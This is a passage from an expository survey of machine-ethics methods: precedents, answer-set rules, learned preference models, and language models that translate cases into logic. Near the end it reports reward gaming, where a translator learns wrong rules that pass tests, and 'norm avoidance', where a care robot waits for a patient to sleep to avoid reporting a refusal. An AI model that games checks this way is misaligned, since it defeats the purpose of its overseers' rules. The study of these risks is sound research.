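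Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to find out what the readable model was missing. They looked for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed, because the dilemmas where the readable model's predictions are furthest from the data can be anomalies. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. The network had learned from all of these dilemmas, and the anomalous one did not distort its predictions.

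The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The readable model added the penalty for illegal crossing to the penalty for swerving, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Most people saved the person anyway. The researchers therefore added a principle of saving humans over animals. After four rounds of such changes, the readable model also reached 76.8%.

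This is good evidence that an opaque model may have no real advantage in accuracy for choices with a fixed list of features. Reaching this result took a very large dataset, and on small samples the readable models did better than the network from the start. The final model is also less readable than the first, because it includes combinations of up to three features.

One improvement was a separate rule for criminals, which the researchers added because the principle of saving humans over animals made the model worse at predicting choices between criminals and dogs. In a new experiment, people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. The rule makes the model describe people's choices more accurately, but a car should not use it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) finds that benchmarks of this kind use survey data in place of moral facts. Someone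 reading the model's weights could at least find the rule about criminals and delete it, whereas the neural network has no separate rule to remove.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used learned weights much more narrowly. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant. Several sets are often equally large, and the standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. The researchers used human preferences to break these ties.

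The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a policy should and should not consider. Age, habits that affect health and general health were mentioned most often, although the researchers had given age as an example. They then turned these into three yes-or-no features, which gave eight types of patient, and asked 289 people to choose between the two types in every possible pair. This produced 8,092 choices.

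The preferred type, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1. A similar patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score of 1 against 0.24 means that about 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer, not that saving this patient is four times as important. If everyone slightly preferred one patient, the ratio would be enormous even though little was at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the main limitation of the approach to be that it uses such scores to measure social benefit.

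The researchers tested whether the problem mattered. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each type. Only the ranking had much effect, because the scores were used only to break ties.

The ranking had a large effect on some people. In 20 simulations of five years each, the original and modified algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. But the modified algorithm matched the most preferred type of patient nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of blood types, since the others nearly always found a donor anyway.

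The care robot's builders could divide decisions between rules and learned weights in the same way. A written rule would require the robot to tell the nurse about any serious harm to a third person, and the weights would be used only for choices the rules left open. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need more detailed features and input from patients, donors and doctors.

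### Delphi and questions in ordinary language

All of these models need somebody to describe each case with a fixed list of features, but Delphi accepts questions in ordinary sentences. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training data, 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Crowdworkers had supplied these judgments for existing datasets on social norms, moral judgments, short stories and social prejudice.

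A nurse could therefore type Case F into Delphi, including the fast, and get an answer. The model might have learned something relevant about fasting from a story about a family dinner. This breadth is an advantage, because no one building a case base or a set of rules could write down 1.7 million judgments. But Delphi has no list of features that the nurse could check to see whether the fast affected the answer, and rewording the question might change the answer.

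Delphi's developers presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people think rather than what they should do. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), argues that this distinction fails for a program that issues moral judgments. Even a perfectly representative collection of opinions would be useful only for describing opinions, and a model that answers "it's wrong" helps to create and reinforce a norm. The objection seems right about a robot, which has to act on the output, but less decisive against a researcher who uses the same model to study attitudes and reports its answers as predictions.

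### People who change their answers

Preference models assume that people have preferences stable enough to learn. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 dilemmas, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The larger of the two experiments used answers from 52 people.

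| Dilemmas in the larger experiment | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|
| Three on which nearly everyone agreed | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Three on which people disagreed | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to a repeated dilemma at least once. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so inattention does not seem to explain the changes. Changes were more common when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that people waver when a decision is close.

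The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, only slightly more than models of different people, which agreed 73.4% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent person's models would sometimes disagree, because each model learns from only one session. But models of an artificial participant who always followed the same rule agreed more often than models of the same real person did, 88.6% of the time.

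The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people's choices vary, so this does not refute it. If a nurse's probability of telling is 0.82, the model predicts that the nurse will choose otherwise about 18% of the time. But the variation could come from indifference, a passing mood or a considered change of mind, and only the last gives the builders a reason to update the robot. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this problem, again using kidney dilemmas repeated within and between sessions.

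Instability also interferes with active learning, a popular way of learning from less data. The algorithm chooses each question to be as informative as possible, which usually means asking about a close decision, and people answer those questions least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that builders need to consider how much they expect answers to vary, and what their model assumes about preferences, before they use the method.

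Case-based programs are at least as vulnerable to inconsistent judgments as preference models are. If a nurse would decide a close case differently on another day, a single decision sets a precedent based on that day's mood. A preference model trained on repeated answers would record that the case was close. Repeating questions would therefore also help people building a case base, and they could leave a case undecided when the staff keep changing their minds.

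### Decisions that do not fit a sum of weights

People may also decide in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants explained which features mattered and talked through their reasoning in three choices between patients.

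Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature's value nonlinearly. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so some participants counted time on the waiting list only if it fell within that range. Several ignored small differences, even in features they considered relevant. A model that adds the same weight for each dependent would treat an increase from none to one the same as an increase from three to four, which misrepresents people who care only whether a patient has any.

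Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some judgments or said more information might change their minds. Participants also gave different reasons for using the same feature. One favoured patients who had waited a long time because they had suffered more, and another because waiting in turn is fair. These two people would choose the same patient in many pairs, so their fitted weights could be identical. They might disagree about a patient who had waited a long time without suffering, and the weights could not predict that disagreement.

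Keswani and colleagues argue that a moral model should match the process behind people's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. The example of the polite patient supports their argument. But the interviews provide only moderate evidence about process, because the sample was small and people's explanations of their own choices are not always accurate.

The findings are also evidence against simple models more than against learning in general. A decision tree can represent a threshold, and a builder can add "has any dependents" as a feature. Boerstler and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on each person's choices, and their average accuracy was 89% to 91%. However, a large collection of trees is harder to read than a list of weights. In ASP a threshold takes one line, as in the rule about stroke risk, but somebody has to know that people use it. *Towards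 Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) and *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) continue the work on both problems.

### The case for learning preferences

Existing case bases and rule sets are small, and a few people wrote them. One ethicist's judgments trained much of MedEthEx, while the Moral Machine models drew on those of more than a million people. Supporters of precedents and rules can easily underrate preference models by comparing them with an ideal case base or a complete set of rules rather than with existing ones.

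1. Any moral program for ordinary life has to deal with far more situations than its builders can write down.
2. People can choose between two options even when they cannot state a rule or give a good reason, so researchers can collect choices from many more people than could write rules.
3. A model fitted to these choices gives an answer for every case that its inputs can describe.
4. It can also indicate how close the decision is, which rules and precedents rarely do.
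5. When many people contribute, their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The combined judgment may therefore be better than that of any one of them, a possibility that Noothigattu and colleagues take from earlier work by Vincent Conitzer and others.
6. A robot that has to act is therefore likely to do better with a preference model than with rules that are silent or precedents that leave the case open.

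Suppose a patient is slightly confused, the harm is moderate, the dose can wait an hour and the patient has refused twice before. None of these facts would settle the decision alone, but a preference model can add up many such weak considerations and adjust smoothly as each one changes. With rules, somebody has to choose a cutoff for each consideration, and a patient just below a cutoff gets different treatment from one just above it.

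Preference models are also easier to test. Researchers can set aside some of the choices and check whether the model predicts them, as Kim and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues did. Few of the rule-based programs have been tested in a comparable way.

The fifth point is the most doubtful. Mistakes cancel only if people make them independently, and averaging does not remove a prejudice that most people share. The rule about criminals and dogs came from millions of choices, and more data would only have made it more precise. The third point also depends on the inputs, as the zero weight for fasting shows. Even so, the argument seems sound for frequent, low-stakes decisions in which people agree on what is relevant and disagree only about how to weigh it.

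### Seven points of comparison

None of the studies described here ran a precedent-based program, an answer-set program and a preference model on the same moral cases. The comparison therefore has to rely on how each one works and on separate tests. Those tests measure different things, so MoralDM's 11 out of 12, GenEth's 88% and the readable Moral Machine model's 76.8% cannot be ranked against each other.

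| | Precedents (reason model) | Answer-set rules | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | single decisions with reasons | no examples, but people must write the rules | hundreds to millions of choices |
| Coverage | leaves some cases open | cases to which a rule applies | every case its inputs can describe |
| A factor nobody has weighed | can leave the case open | has no effect without a rule | has no effect on a list of weights, and an unpredictable one on a neural network |
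| Consistency | rules out new contradictions | can have no answer set or several | one score for each option |
| Explanation | an earlier case and its reason | a derivation | a list of weights, or nothing readable |
| Correction | overrule a decision | change a rule | change a weight, or collect more choices and refit |
| Whose values | the people who decided the cases | the people who wrote the rules | the people who answered, and those who chose the questions |

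A preference model is consistent in a narrow sense. GenEth's principle could rank each of two actions above the other, which is impossible for a program that gives every option a single score. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that their method is stable, meaning that removing a losing option never changes the choice among the rest. A stable model can still score options wrongly, for example by consistently undervaluing fasting patients.

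A list of weights explains a decision as faithfully as a proof tree does. The robot can report, for example, that serious harm contributed 2.5 and competence 1.0. But as with learned similarity weights, the only justification for these numbers is that they fit the data, whereas a recorded precedent includes a reason that somebody gave. Neither kind of explanation is certain to help, since explanations can make people follow bad advice more often.

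The largest practical difference is in how people correct each system. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee decides that the robot should respect the refusal in Case E. The committee can record one decision if the system uses precedents, or add an exception for patients who are both competent and informed if it uses rules. Adding one more choice to the 5,000 used to train a preference model hardly changes it. The builders could instead raise the weight of being informed from 0.5 to more than 1.5, but this would also change the probability in every other case with an informed patient. If the model were a neural network, it would have no single weight for being informed that they could raise.

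Averaging can also hide the values of the people most affected. Suppose that 5% of respondents give fasting a weight of 4 and everyone else gives it zero. The average is 0.2, so the probability of telling the nurse in Case F falls only from 0.82 to 0.79. For the 5% alone, it would be 0.08. If most patients who fast belong to that group, the robot would override them because of the preferences of people who never fast. Boerstler and colleagues mention this danger to minority opinions when they discuss aggregation. A separate model for each patient, like those Kim and colleagues developed, would avoid this problem, but the hospital would then have to decide when a patient's own preferences should settle the matter.

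Builders can combine the two approaches. When weak constraints are all on the same level, an answer-set solver minimizes the total penalty, which is the same arithmetic as maximizing the total weight. A hospital could therefore learn the penalties from its staff's choices, use ordinary constraints for the few duties that nobody may trade away, and let the ethics committee add exceptions by hand. Most of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would probably prefer something like this to a learned model alone, since 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys and 17 wanted people to supervise it closely.

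## Language models that reason from cases or write logic programs

Before a program can apply precedents, answer-set rules or weighted preferences, somebody has to turn a patient's refusal into factors, symbols or features. A language model can start from a nurse's note in ordinary English. Suppose the note for Case F says that the patient won't take her two o'clock tablet because it is Ramadan. A case-based program could use a language model to compare this note with notes about earlier refusals and pick out the relevant ones. A rule-based program could use the model to translate the note into facts such as "competent" and "fasting", and a solver would then make the decision. Either way, the model does work that people did for older programs, and it can make mistakes that those programs could not.

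### Building a collection of cases

Feng and colleagues designed their case repository to guide how language models respond to people's questions. They illustrate the process with legal advice.

1. **Collect seed cases.** They gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
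2. **Ask experts what matters.** In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five types of response: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types were appropriate for each case and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these facts included where it operates, whether children play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.
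3. **Vary the cases.** GPT-4 receives a seed case and one of the experts' dimensions, and writes new cases that differ along it. In one version of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data. In another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company.
4. **Collect judgments.** Members of the public rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also correct the cases that GPT-4 wrote.

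The third step seems the most useful for moral programs, because it can show which facts make a difference. The care robot's builders could write several versions of one refusal, with the harm developing in an hour, by the evening or by the next morning. If the staff's judgments changed between two versions, the builders would know roughly where the threshold lies. Truth-Teller's graders wanted this kind of "what if" analysis, but people would have had to write each variation by hand.

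However, GPT-4 did not keep everything else the same in the printed example. The owner originally asked about general legal strategy, while all three variations ask about privacy law, advertising rules and consent. If people judged a variation differently from the original, the narrower question could be the reason. Comparing the variations with each other is safer because they all ask about the same topics.

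The public judgments also contain less information than a precedent in the reason model. The experts explain their choices, but the rating questions do not ask the public for reasons, so the ratings cannot establish that one consideration outranks another. The ratings also concern the type of response, not the content of the advice. A similar repository for the care robot might establish that the robot should ask a follow-up question about a fast, but not whether it should then respect the refusal. Feng and colleagues present a process and sample cases but report no results from the public ratings.

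### Precedents compared with written rules

In *Case Law Grounding* (2025), Chen and Zhang, two members of the same team, tested whether past decisions are a better guide than written rules. In one task, people or a language model decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the moderators' own decisions were the correct answers. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating by people with a similar history of seeing toxic posts or being the target of them.

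For each new comment or post, the case-based method worked as follows.

1. A program represented the text as an embedding and retrieved the 15 past cases closest to it.
2. A person or the language model marked each retrieved case as relevant or not. The model saw one past case at a time.
3. The program adopted the most common decision among the relevant cases. If there was a tie, or if no case was relevant, it used the closest case to settle the matter.

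For comparison, other participants in the 95-person study used the community's published rules or a list of signs of toxicity. The model did the same in a separate test. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the case-based method was than the rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
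| Toxicity, raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Comments in Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Comments in Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Comments in AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large improvements, but "accurate" meant matching a group's past decisions, and only the case-based method supplied other decisions by that group. The results are therefore good evidence that a community's published rules leave out much of its practice, but they do not show that precedents lead to morally better decisions. A robot that used this method well would override refusals too quickly if the hospital's nurses had done so.

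The human results also come from few cases. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and Chen and Zhang obtained only one batch for Coronavirus. The language model was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is now old, so the size of the benefit may differ for current models.

Participants also made their own decisions after looking at the past cases, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where the case-based method beat the rules, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based ones. People apparently gained little from reading relevant cases unless a program counted the votes for them. In AmItheAsshole, where people discuss who was at fault in a personal conflict, free decisions were, by contrast, 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that this group may have differed from the others because its moderators tolerate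 ambiguous comments.

The counting might also explain much of the benefit without the language model. A program could skip the second step and take the most common decision among all 15 retrieved cases, which is a version of the old nearest-case method. Chen and Zhang plot this simpler method's accuracy but report no test of whether selecting the relevant cases improves on it. They also found no single best number of cases to retrieve. Accuracy levelled off at three or five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in Games.

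Chen and Zhang call their precedents binding, but in a weaker sense than in the reason model, where one earlier decision can settle a new case. In Chen and Zhang's approach, two contrary decisions can outvote that one.

### Caputo's argument for combining principles and cases

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that developers should use principles and cases together. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wrote the essay in 2024 and has since started working with the researchers behind the case repository. He compares their approach with Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles that a language model uses to give feedback on responses during training.

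1. A general principle leaves its interpretation to the model. Researchers who trained a model to do roughly what is "good for humanity" found that it behaved quite well, but they warned that its idea of the good would come from its training data.
2. Decided cases make a principle more specific, as court decisions do for the words of a statute.
3. Cases are not enough by themselves, because any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Some principle has to determine which similarities matter.
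4. People should therefore choose principles and have a language model write difficult cases that test them. People would then decide those cases and explain their decisions, which would guide the model's later answers.
5. Higher principles should determine what happens when ordinary ones conflict, including when to protect a minority from the majority's preferences.

Suppose the hospital's staff choose the principle "respect patients' beliefs". A language model could write one case about a religious fast and another about a patient who believes a false rumour that the tablets are poisoned. The staff might apply the principle to the first case and not the second, which would give the robot far more information than the principle alone. Two nurses might also agree about the fast for different reasons, one because of autonomy and the other because patients need to trust the staff. The legal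 scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. The commission that inspired the revival of casuistry reached many such agreements.

One of several objections Caputo discusses is that the argument is circular, since principles get their meaning from cases and cases need principles to connect them. Sunstein answers that people already share a rough understanding of words and some firm judgments about particular cases, and can build on these. This seems right for people, but a language model starts from its training data, which reduces the problem in the first step without removing it.

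Another objection is that people can choose an analogy to fit the result they want. In *Buck v. Bell*, the United States Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will, and Justice Holmes supported the decision with an analogy. Sunstein replies that Holmes was really reasoning from a very general principle of public welfare and did not consider all the relevant precedents. This is a good defence of careful analogy, but it helps only if somebody checks which precedents the decision-maker ignored, and few people would do so for each of a language model's answers.

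Caputo himself objects that experts choose how the cases in the repository vary, which excludes considerations that matter to other people. He would have a language model vary the cases freely and let the public discuss the results. However, the model's variations could be just as narrow as the experts' and harder to question. It would probably be better to keep the experts and also invite suggestions from patients. Caputo also acknowledges that people could not judge enough cases to reveal every relevant difference.

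The higher principles are meant to deal with the problem of majority rule. In an experiment by the company Anthropic, about 1,000 people helped write a set of 75 principles, but the set left out principles that only a minority favoured. Caputo wants models to recognise when minority rights should come first, but says it is unclear how developers could train them to do this. His proposals are untested, and he calls for experiments to find out which work.

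Caputo's comparison between precedents and a model's training data seems less convincing. A precedent constrains later judges because a court with authority decided the case. A sentence from a website influences a model only because somebody included it in the data, and its inclusion gives nobody a reason to follow it.

### Translating a situation into logic

Language models can also write the formal descriptions that solvers need. Heydari and Leowald propose a design for law in which a language model translates statutes and facts into a formal language based on Catala. A small program that contains no language model then checks the translation. If the translation passes, a language model explains the steps in ordinary English.

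The checking program uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. To prove that a tax can never be negative, the program uses Z3 to search for an input that makes it negative. If none exists, the property holds in every case. A hospital could use the same method to check that its robot never respects a refusal from a patient whom staff have recorded as not competent.

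When a question requires judgment, the program can check only the structure of the language model's answer. Heydari and Leowald give the example of whether an activity affects commerce between American states enough for Congress to regulate it. The courts consider five factors, such as whether the activity is economic. The language model marks each factor as supporting regulation, opposing it or neutral, and must write a justification. The program checks that the model covered all five factors in the right order, but can't check whether it marked them correctly.

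Even this limited check could help in Case F. If the formal language required an entry for the patient's reason for refusing, the language model could not omit the reason, though it could still misclassify it.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies Z3 to moral dilemmas. The language model Gemma-4 31B reads a passage, identifies the dilemmas in it and encodes the facts and the competing duties as formulas. It is instructed to make the duties contradict each other where possible, for example by having one require X and the other require not-X. This can create a conflict that was not in the original situation. Here are two ways to encode the duties to protect the patient's health and to respect the fast.

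```
; first encoding
(assert gives_dose)
(assert (not gives_dose))

; second encoding
(assert (or dose_at_two dose_after_sunset))
(assert (not dose_at_two))
```

In the first encoding, Z3 will correctly report that the robot cannot fulfil both duties. In the second, it will find that the robot can do so by bringing the dose after sunset. If the dose can wait, the dilemma in the first encoding exists only because the translation left out the time of day, and the solver's output would not reveal that omission.

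### Errors in translation and errors in reasoning

When a language model answers a moral question by itself, it can misunderstand the situation or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A solver nearly eliminates invalid conclusions. For the types of arithmetic that Heydari and Leowald plan to use, if Z3 reports that a property has no exceptions, it has none. The model can still misunderstand the situation, and the published figures for that error are harder to interpret.

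- Heydari and Leowald cite work by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, who had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala. The code was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. The other 11.2% is not very dangerous, because the software rejects it automatically. The figure does not show how much of the valid code stated the law correctly.
- They also cite Bayless and colleagues, who made several translations of the same text and used symbolic methods to check whether they were equivalent. This achieved 99% soundness, which means that the system very rarely certified something false. But a system can be sound without being very useful if it declines to answer whenever its translations disagree.
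- In a third study they cite, Kant and colleagues found that language models judged contract coverage better when researchers guided how they wrote the logic. Without guidance, writing logic often made the results worse than simply asking the model.

Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their design against other systems. None of these figures concerns moral questions, where errors may be more common because terms such as "competent" have less settled meanings than terms in tax law.

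A translation can also be wrong even when it is valid and plausible. Suppose the staff ask a language model to encode the rule that the robot should respect a competent patient's refusal unless missing the dose does serious harm. The model could write either of these lines.

```
respect :- refuses, competent, not serious_harm.
respect :- refuses, competent, -serious_harm.
```

Both are valid ASP, but only the first lets the robot respect the refusal when nobody has recorded the harm. The staff's sentence could mean either, so the language model would choose for them. They would discover this only by testing the program on a patient whose harm was unknown.

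Translating the hospital's rules is safer than translating each patient's situation, even though a mistake in a rule affects many patients instead of one. The staff can study the rules for weeks before using the robot, but the robot may act on a mistaken fact about a patient within seconds.

Heydari and Leowald also want to use the checking program to train the translator. A translation would earn full reward if it passed every test, partial reward if it was well formed but failed, and none otherwise. They argue that a model cannot game this reward, because the program never certifies an invalid step. This seems too optimistic, since a program can encode the wrong rule, as they accept elsewhere, and a translator could learn to write wrong rules that happen to pass the tests. More varied tests would reduce the problem.

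A related problem has already appeared in work on agents that learn by trial and error. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines such an agent with a symbolic supervisor based partly on Jiminy, the program that weighs arguments from different parties. The supervisor determines whether a norm applies, and an algorithm learns the exceptions to norms from data, without a language model. Alcaraz observed that agents can learn to exploit the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For example, a care robot that had to report every refusal unless the patient was asleep might learn to wait until the patient fell asleep. Every step would pass the supervisor's checks, but the robot would defeat the purpose of the rule.

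### What a person can still check

A system that includes a language model is even less likely to have all four kinds of transparency together. A hospital's staff can still read every case in a repository or every rule in an ASP program, and they can use those cases or rules with a different model. But they will find it harder to tell whether an explanation of a single decision is faithful.

The last step of Chen and Zhang's method is fully transparent. If the model marks five past comments as relevant and the moderators removed three of them, anyone can see why the program removes the new one. But when the model judges whether a past comment is relevant, its input also includes the moderators' decision on that comment. If something in the new comment already tilts the model toward removal, it could mark the removed comments as relevant and reject the rest. The precedents would then look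 like the basis for the decision, even though the tilt toward removal had partly determined which ones were selected. Builders could test for this by hiding the past decisions during selection and checking whether the model still selects the same comments.

A system in which the language model writes the whole decision gives less evidence of how the decision was reached. It might respect the refusal in Case F and cite an earlier patient who fasted, but the same model wrote that citation too. Recent research indicates that a language model's written reasoning does not reliably show what produced its answer. Heydari and Leowald propose using a program to check that the cited case exists and is quoted accurately, which would catch invented precedents. To find out whether a precedent mattered, the builders could remove it and run the system again. If the answer stays the same, the precedent was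 probably not necessary, although another case may have taken its place.

A solver's proof is exact, but it starts from symbols that an opaque language model chose. If the model translates the note about Ramadan into "refuses", "competent" and "serious_harm", the proof tree will be valid but will omit the fast. The model could also record a moderate harm as serious because of an irrelevant remark in the note, such as a comment that the patient was rude. Builders can test for this by changing only that remark and checking whether the symbols change.

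They can also show people what the translation says. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025), a language model turns software engineering dilemmas from Prolog, an older logic programming language, back into plain English so that people can review them. A nurse who read "the patient is competent, and missing the dose does serious harm" would probably notice that the fast was missing. Fixed sentences like those in s(CASP) seem safer here than a language model's paraphrase, because a fluent paraphrase might include details that are not in the symbols. The same risk applies to the explanations in Heydari and Leowald's design. Since the language model writes them after the checks, a mistake cannot change the result, but it can mislead a nurse who reads only the explanation.

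Ideally, the nurse should see the extracted facts before the solver runs. Confirming three or four facts takes a few seconds, and no recommendation exists yet to influence her. In the insulin experiments, people who received explanations followed the system's advice more often even when it was wrong, so a nurse who first saw the facts at the bottom of a finished proof might be less likely to question them.
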